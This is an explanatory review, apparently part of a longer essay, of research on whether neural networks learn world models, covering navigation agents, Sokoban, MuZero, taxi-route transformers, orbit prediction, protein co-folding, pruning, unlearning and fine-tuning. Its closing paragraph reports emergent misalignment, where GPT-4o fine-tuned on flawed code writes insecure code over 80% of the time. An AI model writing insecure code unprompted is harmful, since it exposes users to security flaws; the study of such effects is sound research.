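Agents that learn from rewards don't have to predict anyone's moves, and their rewards may not be based on most of what surrounds them. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents knew where the goal was relative to the start and could sense how far they had moved and turned, but they couldn't sense walls or furniture, even by touch. They earned rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

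The blind agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never been in. An agent that could see depth reached it 94.0% of the time, though it took much more direct routes. The blind agents relied on memory. Without it, their success rate fell to nearly zero. They kept improving as they were allowed to remember more, up to about a thousand steps.

The memory recorded collisions. An agent that tries to move forward and doesn't move has probably hit something. A linear probe could read from the memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision, and ten of the memory's 3,072 units were enough for 96%. The agents spent most of their time close to walls, which they used as guides.

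The memory also contained information about the layout of the house. Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the memory, showing where an agent could walk, and the plans were surprisingly detailed. A record of the agent's route would be enough to draw part of such a plan, since the places along the route aren't walls.

After a blind agent had found its way from one point to another, the researchers also transferred its memory to a second blind agent. The second agent did far better on the same journey, in either direction, than it did without this memory, and it skipped many of the first agent's detours and dead ends. Part of the reason was that the first agent's memory had dropped the detours, whereas a person who takes a shortcut like this usually has a map that covers more than the route they walked. Wijmans and colleagues found that the agents' maps mainly preserved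 features relevant to reaching the goal.

Agents can find a goal without a map. A simple algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets succeeded every time, as long as the researchers told it whether to turn left or right. But it scored only 46% on route efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the blind agents, where 100% would mean always taking the shortest path. The agents' maps therefore went beyond the minimum needed to arrive. This makes them better evidence of breadth than the Othello board, since it is hard to predict Othello moves well without representing the board. The agents' maps are still quite narrow, though, because they leave out rooms that turned out to be dead ends.

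Variety in training mattered, as it did for Xie and colleagues' image networks. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in just one house with fixed coordinates, it memorized the shortest routes and didn't learn to follow walls. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban well. The agent is model-free, so it has no separate component for predicting what its actions will do. They investigated whether it had learned to plan anyway, that is, to form possible sequences of actions, judge them by their predicted consequences and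 act on the result.

Bush and colleagues used probes to predict the agent's later moves from its internal activity. Finding the boxes' current positions there would have proved little, because the agent sees the whole board. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. The correct answers depended on what the agent went on to do, so the researchers could score the probes only after each game ended. The probes predicted these moves much better from the agent's activity than from the board itself.

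The readings usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The agent could revise these paths before acting on them. In one example, it started with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. It extended paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often working on several at once. Bush and colleagues could edit the plans to make the agent form and carry out different ones, so the plans affected its behavior. The plans emerged during training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation before moving.

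To form such plans, the agent must represent something about how boxes move when it pushes them. This knowledge of transitions appeared in an agent with one kind of goal, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem guarantees it only for agents that can achieve a wide variety of goals. The plans are good evidence that the agent uses this knowledge, but not that its representations are broad, because the researchers probed only for properties directly relevant to solving the puzzle.

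### MuZero's learned model

DeepMind's MuZero uses a separate model of its surroundings to plan. The model turns an observation into an internal state, then predicts how that state will change after each possible action and what reward will follow. The model is trained only to predict rewards, how well the agent will do from then on, and which actions the agent prefers, not the next observation. In principle, it can ignore everything else, as value equivalence allows.

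He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well it predicts rewards. They trained 80 agents on three games: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. From a given state, they compared the rewards for a sequence of h actions in the real game, r, with the rewards the model predicted, u. The error was

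|(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁) − (u₀ + γu₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹uₕ₋₁)|

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The error was close to zero for short sequences that the agent itself would choose, and it grew with the length of the sequence. He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole game and four in the others. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model's predictions were.

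This limits what MuZero can discover by planning. In the pole and landing games, models from early in training badly mispredicted the rewards of the better strategies that the same agents learned later. An agent can't find a good strategy by searching a model that mispredicts that strategy's rewards. MuZero normally concentrates its search on actions it already favors. When He and colleagues removed this preference and made it search freely with its learned model, it failed completely in the landing game and in Breakout. The preference therefore also helps by keeping the search where the model is accurate.

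MuZero's model therefore covers a narrow range of behavior. He et al. didn't probe its internal states, so their results don't show whether those states encode details such as the position of the ball in Breakout. Even if a state recorded the ball's position exactly, the model could still fail to predict what happens after an unusual series of moves.

### Systems trained to predict the next frame

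IRIS and DIAMOND learn to predict what the screen will show next, so their task covers almost everything visible. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols, and a transformer predicts the symbols that follow. DIAMOND starts from random noise and refines it into the next frame. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed both systems on 10,000 frames from Breakout and 10,000 from Pong, a simple version of table tennis. The table gives the best R² of a linear probe for Breakout.

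| Property | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The high figures for the paddle and the score aren't evidence of what the systems learned, because a probe can read both from the pixels. The pixels also show where the ball is, but a linear probe couldn't extract its position from them. The probe's R² was negative, which means it did worse than guessing the average position every time. The trained systems made the ball's position much easier to extract. In IRIS, most of this improvement came from the part that compresses each frame. A probe of that part reached an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer added only 0.02.

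Zhang also probed an untrained network and got scores of about −1.2 for all four properties. This is strange for the paddle and the score, which are easy to read from the pixels. The untrained network may have been an unusually poor baseline, so the comparison with raw pixels is more informative.

Zhang tested whether IRIS used what the probes had found by shifting its activity along the probes' directions and measuring how much its predictions changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang takes this as confirmation that IRIS uses these representations. It is much weaker evidence than the Othello edits, because a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. The Othello researchers checked that the network predicted the moves legal on the edited board. An equivalent test of IRIS would check whether the ball moved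 to the intended place in the next predicted frame.

Predicting frames is a broader task than winning, and a player trained on rewards can learn to depend on specific details. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a Breakout player whose performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels. This failure shows that the player's choices depended on the paddle's usual height, but it doesn't show what the player encoded.

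A broad objective has its own bias, however. The ball matters more than almost anything else in Breakout, yet both systems represented it less accurately than any other property. It covers only a few pixels, so a system that misplaces it can still predict most of the frame correctly. In Pong, which has no bricks and fewer objects to track, both systems represented the ball's position much better, with an R² of at least 0.95.

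## Testing whether a good predictor can answer new questions

A probe can show that a network encodes a game board or the layout of a house, but not whether that information is useful for other tasks. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network, by changing the conditions it was trained under or by having it learn a related task from a few examples. If the network has learned the structure behind its training data, that structure should help in both cases. Similarly, a taxi driver who knows the streets, and not just a set of memorized routes, can get around a closed road or recover from a wrong turn.

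### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, put transformers in roughly the taxi driver's position. They represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The transformers learned to predict the next direction without seeing a map. One transformer trained on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if traffic slowed some streets, and a third on random walks.

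All three networks did well by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns. The first network generated routes between new pairs of points, and 97% of these were the shortest possible. A linear probe could identify the current intersection at least 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model represents the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

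Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. Suppose two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination. Any continuation legal for one is legal for the other, so a network with a consistent map should accept the same continuations after both routes. They call this *compression*. If the taxis are at different intersections, some continuation will be legal for only one of them, and the network should accept it only for that taxi. They call this *distinction*.

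The network accepts a continuation of a route if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. Compression requires the network to accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same place. There are far too many continuations to list, so the researchers generated 30 after one route and checked whether the network accepted them after the other. A single rejected move gave the pair a score of zero. For distinction, recall is the share of real differences between two places that also appeared in the network's accepted continuations, and precision is the share of differences in those accepted continuations that were real.

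The researchers also simulated detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
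| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first two networks have low recall partly because of their task. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to other legal turns, so it would miss most of the differences between two places. But the task doesn't explain their poor compression scores, because the shortest route from an intersection to a destination is the same however the taxi got there. It doesn't explain their poor performance after detours either, because a network that treated its position after a detour like any other starting point could continue using what it had already learned. What these networks learned about routes seems to depend on how the taxi reached an intersection.

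Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map implied by the routes that the random-walk network generated between 6,400 pairs of points. Their algorithm added a false street only when it couldn't otherwise fit a route. The map still had streets pointing in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

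The two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained also differed on these measures. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and 97% of its games stayed legal when random moves replaced 10% of its own. The one trained on expert games scored 0.00, and 5% of its games stayed legal. Expert games and shortest routes leave out most of the positions that a random player or driver reaches, so a network trained on them gets little practice with those positions.

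### An accurate map and a lost position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map of Manhattan inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They also edited the encoded position to put the taxi next to its destination, then checked whether the network's next move would reach the destination. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, so the network uses its map to choose moves.

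The map includes the streets as well as the intersections. When the researchers inserted the signal for one intersection and gave the network a move, the signal that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. This is the kind of knowledge a transition model contains. A separate signal encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the network still made legal moves but became much worse at reaching distant places.

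Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to how the network stores the taxi's position. It packs the signals for 4,516 intersections mostly into 244 dimensions, so the signals overlap. The routes used to draw the map had a median of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with 9 in training. When the taxi is late in a ride but still far from its destination, the signal for its true position weakens. Signals for other intersections can then promote moves that are legal at those intersections but not at the taxi's. Removing this interference cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure.

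They also reexamined the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network's activity at the end of both routes indicated the correct intersection. 94 of those pairs still failed the test because the network lost its position later, during the continuations. When they kept the same routes but moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although they could still read the shared intersection from the network's activity almost every time.

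So the random-walk network's compression score is poor evidence that it has no coherent map. The score is still good evidence about reliability, because a coherent map is no use if the network fails to navigate with it. The shortest-route networks did much worse on compression, distinction and detours, and their problems may be more fundamental.

The training objective contributes to these failures. A transformer can look back at every earlier move, so it can learn to predict the next one without summarizing the past in a single compact state. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train the network to predict both the next symbol and, given that symbol and its current internal state, its own next state. They prove that if training fully succeeds at both tasks, each state contains all the information from the past that is relevant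 to predicting the future. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several turns at once improves compression on the Manhattan routes.

### Learning from a hundred examples

Detours change the conditions but keep the same task, whereas *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives networks new tasks. Many different rules can fit the same small set of examples, and a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some of these rules rather than others. If a network has learned about Othello boards, it should tend to settle on rules that depend on the board.

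Their *inductive bias probe* works as follows for Othello. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the board it leads to, and then have it label new lists. They repeat this with 100 different labelings. A board that was missing from the examples has no correct label, but two lists of moves that lead to the same board should still get the same label as each other. Over many labelings, lists that lead to different boards should often get different labels. For two lists x and x′ and a fine-tuned network m, the two scores are

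respecting the board = P(m(x) = m(x′), given the same board)

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given different boards)

and the researchers rescale both so that 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same examples, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning Othello hadn't helped. The trained network more often confused boards with the same legal moves, scoring 0.46 for distinguishing those and 0.63 for the rest. This looks like a narrow representation, since the network was trained to predict legal moves.

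Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, which represents intersections with the same legal moves in similar ways. But a probe can still identify individual intersections from that network's representations, so grouping by legal moves doesn't mean the other distinctions are gone.

Vafa and colleagues got a more favorable result in another experiment from the same study, in which they fine-tuned the networks to report simple facts about the board after each move.

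| Fact about the board | Untrained transformer | Transformer trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Whether black or white has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether black has more discs along the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Knowledge of the board clearly carried over to these tasks. The difference is probably because each of these facts is a simple function of the individual squares, and earlier probes showed that Othello networks encode the board square by square. A random labeling can give opposite labels to two boards that differ by one disc. A network that represents the squares separately will tend to give such boards the same label, which the inductive bias probe penalizes.

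Fine-tuning can also fail to use knowledge a network already has, because it changes the weights in whatever way most quickly reduces the error on the new examples, which need not involve the existing representation. Park's network had a clean map of the world's cities, but when it learned the distances to new cities, it didn't place them on that map properly. Failure on a new task is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is absent. Success is much better evidence that something useful carried over, as long as an untrained network does worse with the same examples.

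### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This let astronomers predict where the planets would be but didn't explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that applies to much else besides planets. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law behind them.

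A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, predicted the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

They then fine-tuned it to report the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

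where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In one test, they supplied the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system. The network's estimates for the other positions were poor. In a larger test on thousands of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's estimates. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

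As a control, the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It estimated each force from the two most similar labeled cases, and symbolic regression on its estimates recovered Newton's law for all five samples. The examples were therefore enough for a learner that already had the right description of the planets. However, the odd formulas don't necessarily mean that the network contains five separate laws, because symbolic regression returns strange formulas whenever the estimates it fits are poor.

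The test may have been unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit and the network couldn't have worked it out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true forces from every test system among the examples. The masses in a system don't change, so the other forces in it vary only with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses noticeably affect the motion. This time the formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

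### Ellipses, forces and a short memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of numbers, so neighboring positions are initially unrelated. After training, they found that a linear probe could read a coordinate from its bin's numbers with an R² of only about 0.86. When they plotted the probe's readings for a circular orbit, they got a few blurred clumps. Each bin still has its own list of numbers, so no information is missing, but distances are hard to calculate from coordinates in this form.

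In a smaller experiment with simple waves, they found that the quality of this internal map depended on the number of bins, V, and the number of positions in the training data, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

A network that takes the coordinates as ordinary numbers doesn't have to learn this map. Vafa and colleagues had tried such a network and found that it predicted less well. Liu and colleagues explain that a network predicting a long stretch of an orbit has to build on its own earlier predictions, so small errors add up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than networks with bins,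 whatever the amount of data.

Even this network didn't represent orbits in Newton's terms. It received up to 100 past positions as input. A linear probe could recover the shape and direction of the ellipse from its activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for the force was only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues gave a network only two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

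A standard approximation shows why the window matters. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where x is its position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions gets the first two terms from its input and has to work out the third, so it needs something equivalent to the force. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve. It also predicts more accurately, because the ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Each network learned what it needed to predict orbits from the positions available to it, so neither is clear evidence of a representation broader than the task.

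Liu and colleagues' experiment was also simpler than the original. The sun's pull at a given distance was the same in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's current position, which the network received directly. Their evidence comes from probes, which show only that the short-window network encodes forces. Repeating the fine-tuning test on that network would show whether it can learn to output forces from a few examples and whether its estimates follow Newton's law.

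### Proteins with altered binding sites

Researchers now use predictive networks in drug discovery, where it matters whether the networks have learned some physics. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape, and many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in that shape, called a binding site. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict a protein's shape together with the position of a small molecule attached to it. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of the molecules within two ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) of their true position, compared with 38% for an earlier deep-learning method.

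Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered proteins' binding sites so that the molecules that normally bind there should no longer fit, then checked whether four co-folding models still placed them there. They started with the protein CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. In one version they replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid. In another they used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that fills the pocket. In a third they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. They also ran physical simulations to find out how often ATP would stay in the pocket.

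| Binding site | Time ATP stays bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | All place ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine | 42% | All leave it there |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | Two leave it there; the others move it but still favor the pocket |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | Still in or near the pocket, in some cases with overlapping atoms |

The glycine result isn't much of a failure, since ATP would often stay there anyway, but the other two results are failures because those pockets had no room for ATP. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, but three of the four models behaved the same way with a protein and drug that weren't in it. Masters and colleagues also altered 285 complexes in these ways and gave them to AlphaFold 3. More than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

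The models did respond to some changes. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to a sugar, which made it bulkier and less able to form the bonds that hold it in the protein's pocket. AlphaFold 3 predicted that the sugar would gradually move out. Chai-1 placed it outside the pocket after the first methyl group, although in the simulation it was still bound 81% of the time. Responding to a change therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the physics, because it may respond too early.

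Part of the problem is the models' input. Besides the protein's own sequence, most of them use the sequences and known structures of related proteins. As Masters and colleagues point out, a database search will probably return the same relatives after a few amino acids change, so much of the input stays the same. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) found some support for this explanation in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 on average predicted the same overall fold even when they replaced 40% of the amino acids with disruptive ones. ESMFold, which doesn't use related sequences, changed its predictions after far fewer replacements, though it isn't known whether the new predictions were right.

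A newer model, Boltz-2, seems to have learned some physics along with much that it memorized. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, sampled its predictions extensively, including very rare ones. When a second drug occupied a molecule's usual pocket, Boltz-2 placed the molecule in another pocket where it is known to bind, although its training data included closely matching structures. But it gave a small protein called chignolin a 0.0025% chance of being unfolded, while the experimental figure is about 45%.

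Co-folding models can still be useful for a new task. *zPocket* (2026) trained a predictor on the frozen internal features of co-folding models to find binding sites from a protein's sequence. The predictor beat existing methods on pockets first recorded after the models' training data ended. But finding where molecules usually bind is close to what these models learned to do, and recognizing familiar kinds of pocket may be enough. Predicting that a molecule will leave an altered pocket, by contrast, requires knowing why the molecule was bound there.

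## Narrowing a model that was first trained broadly

Engineers who need a system for one job, such as writing code or controlling a robot arm, now usually start with a large general model and fine-tune it. The model therefore already has a broad representation when the narrow training begins. Researchers have found that this training sometimes leaves the model's broad knowledge intact and changes only how the model uses it, and sometimes destroys much of that knowledge. In other cases, the model learns a narrow lesson and applies it far outside the job.

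### Skills that networks can't learn on their own

A coding assistant doesn't need information about Roman history, and a smaller network that could only handle code would be cheaper to run and perhaps safer. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether a network can learn a narrow skill without any broader training. They used an artificial task called *compositional multitask sparse parity*. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Each input consists of control bits, which determine the skills the network has to apply, followed by task bits.

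Suppose the first skill is to give the parity of task bits 1 and 4, and the second is to give the parity of task bits 2 and 6. If the task bits are 100111, the right answers are:

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Their values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (first skill) | 1 and 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 01 (second skill) | 2 and 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 11 (both combined) | 1, 2, 4 and 6 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

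Nobody tells the network which task bits count, so it has to work that out from examples.

The main experiment had four basic skills, each using four of 64 task bits, so the combined skill required the parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the combined skill alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They trained another 40 on an equal mixture of the combined skill and the four basic ones. Of these networks, 27 learned the combined skill, typically within 200 million examples, even though it made up only a fifth of the mixture.

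Parity is hard to learn gradually because a network that uses 15 of the right 16 bits still does no better than chance. Four bits are much easier to find, and once a network can calculate the four basic answers, the combined answer is just their parity. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer calculates the basic answers and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn faster than networks with one. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the combined skill from the mixture, so training on the mixture must also help in some other way.

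This resembles Park's crossing task, which a model learned only alongside another task. In both cases, broader training helped the network reach a solution, but the solution may have been narrow. The basic parities are all steps toward the combined one, so a network could keep them and still represent only what its narrow task needs. Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and point out that engineers can train self-driving cars without a broad collection of text.

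### Cutting one skill out of a network

If a narrow skill does need broad training, engineers could train a network broadly and then remove everything else. Michaud and colleagues tried this by *pruning*, which means deleting units. They trained networks on two families of skills, each with three basic parities and their combination, and then tried to keep one combined skill and remove the other. They scored each unit by its effect on the skill they wanted to keep:

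score = |average error with the unit − average error without it|

They deleted the lowest-scoring units first, then briefly retrained the network. The retraining was too short for the network to learn a combined skill from scratch, so if a skill came back, part of the mechanism behind it must have survived the deletion.

The researchers deleted as many units as they could while still being able to restore the wanted skill to 98% accuracy. Often they could then recover some of the unwanted skill too. Some units had high scores for skills in both families, so deleting them would have damaged the skill the researchers wanted to keep. For example, if one unit holds the sum of two properties and another holds their difference, deleting either unit damages both properties. The amount of overlap varied with the networks' random starting weights, and in some networks pruning did remove the unwanted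 skill.

Michaud and colleagues got cleaner results by first training the network on the wanted skill with a penalty on the size of each unit's weights:

penalty = λ × the sum, over all units, of √(sum of the unit's squared weights)

This penalty favors setting all of a unit's weights to zero over shrinking many units slightly. The wanted skill then occupied fewer units, and the researchers couldn't recover the unwanted skill no matter how many units they deleted. A distributed representation is therefore harder to narrow, but it is possible in a small network.

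Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialize it in predicting Python code. After some retraining, the pruned models performed better for their size and amount of training data than models trained from scratch or to imitate a larger model. Deleting units at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting those that seemed to matter least for Python. Apparently the model had no distinct set of Python units, or at least none that this scoring method could find. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so we don't know how well those models still performed on other subjects.

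### A thin wrapper over old abilities

Fine-tuning may change a model much less than its behavior suggests. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that it usually adds a small transformation, which they call a *wrapper*, on top of abilities that remain in place.

One of their experiments used a small transformer trained to count letters in strings, with many examples of counting *a*s but very few of counting *b*s. They fine-tuned it to count *b*s on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The transformer could get these right by counting the *a*s and adding one, and it did badly on strings without this pattern. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate (the setting for how far each training step changes the weights), deleting just 5 to 15 units largely restored its ability to count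 *a*s and made it worse at the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from its activity.

Jain and colleagues then tested models that write short children's stories, fine-tuning them to avoid plot twists and then training them to write twists again. With one fine-tuning method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a model that had never seen any. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the other model. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the samples may have been very small. But the models' prediction errors support the same conclusion, since the fine-tuned models' error fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

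The wrapper claim held less well when Jain and colleagues fine-tuned with a higher learning rate. In the letter-counting experiment, the probe became less accurate at the higher rate if the model had little training on the new task before fine-tuning.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. The researchers trained transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol had several interchangeable expressions, like synonyms. In one experiment, each symbol had six expressions, and the fine-tuning data used only three of them. The transformers soon almost stopped producing the other three, but could still interpret them. When the researchers replaced an expression earlier in a sequence with one of its omitted synonyms, the transformers' activity hardly changed, and they could still use the omitted expressions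 to predict what came next. They began to represent the synonyms differently only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues attribute this slow loss to random noise in the weight updates, which gradually accumulates. If η is the learning rate, then

time until the behavior stops ∝ 1/η

time until the representation decays ∝ 1/η²

Raising the learning rate tenfold makes the behavior stop ten times sooner and the representation decay a hundred times sooner. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that higher learning rates did more damage. Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a transformer trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one. Brief, gentle fine-tuning therefore seems to add only a thin wrapper, but training for long enough can still erase the knowledge underneath.

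Fine-tuning can also help a model use information it already encodes. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that a vision-language model improved at answering questions about diagrams after fine-tuning, although linear probes recovered about as much information from its activity as before.

### How easily removed abilities return

Researchers in *machine unlearning* try to make a network forget part of its training data without retraining it from scratch. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that existing methods for image networks mainly changed the last layer. Measured by CKA, which compares networks' internal representations, the resulting networks were all more similar to the original than to a network retrained without the unwanted data.

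Finding little change in the early layers isn't enough to show that the data left usable traces. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) also found that these layers barely changed, but the same was true of networks retrained without the unwanted data. Early layers represent features that many kinds of image share, so a network can forget one kind without changing them.

A better test is whether the forgotten content comes back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tuned language models on harmless data after unlearning, and the models tended to recover content they had supposedly forgotten. The new data didn't include that content, so the models' weights must have retained much of it.

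More aggressive unlearning can also worsen performance on data the model was meant to retain. In one set of results from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), training a language model to do worse on the unwanted data reduced its accuracy on that data from 78.9% to zero. Its accuracy on the data it was meant to retain also fell to zero, from 65.5%, as did its score on a school mathematics test.

### When fine-tuning destroys broad knowledge

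Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model much worse at other tasks. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), specialized training reduced language models' scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. When asked a question that wasn't about food, one model correctly pointed this out 99.6% of the time before fine-tuning on nutrition, but only 10.7% of the time afterward. These results measure behavior, so they don't establish that the models lost the underlying representations, since Luo and colleagues' transformers stopped using expressions long before they forgot them.

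Robot-control models provide some evidence about how narrowing affects internal representations. Engineers make them by training a vision-language model to output movements. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) compared one such model, OpenVLA, with the vision-language model it came from. OpenVLA had to make a robot arm put a carrot on the board that showed a named color, shape or symbol, while the original model only had to say where that board was. OpenVLA did much worse in nearly every category, especially traffic signs, arrows, public-information signs and weather symbols. It matched the original only on colors, which the researchers think are useful for controlling a robot and already present in its training data.

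Narrow training would produce this pattern if it preserved the distinctions that the new task uses and let others decay. But the two models had to respond in different ways, and OpenVLA might recognize a weather symbol without having learned to connect it to a movement. To look for internal changes, Kachaev and colleagues showed the models household photographs and plotted their activity for the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife". The three words formed separate clusters in the original model and overlapped in OpenVLA. A two-dimensional plot of activity that has thousands of dimensions can be misleading, so this is only moderate evidence that OpenVLA had lost the distinctions.

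A model can learn to control a robot without losing its earlier representations. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) compared a model's activity on text before and after robot training. The similarity (CKA) was only 0.34 after standard training, but 0.91 with a method that keeps the activity close to the original. Of the models compared, the one trained with this method also let probes read the correct robot action most accurately.

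### A narrow lesson that spreads

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Nature* an effect they first reported in 2025 and call *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. The requests didn't mention security, and the responses included no comment or explanation. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

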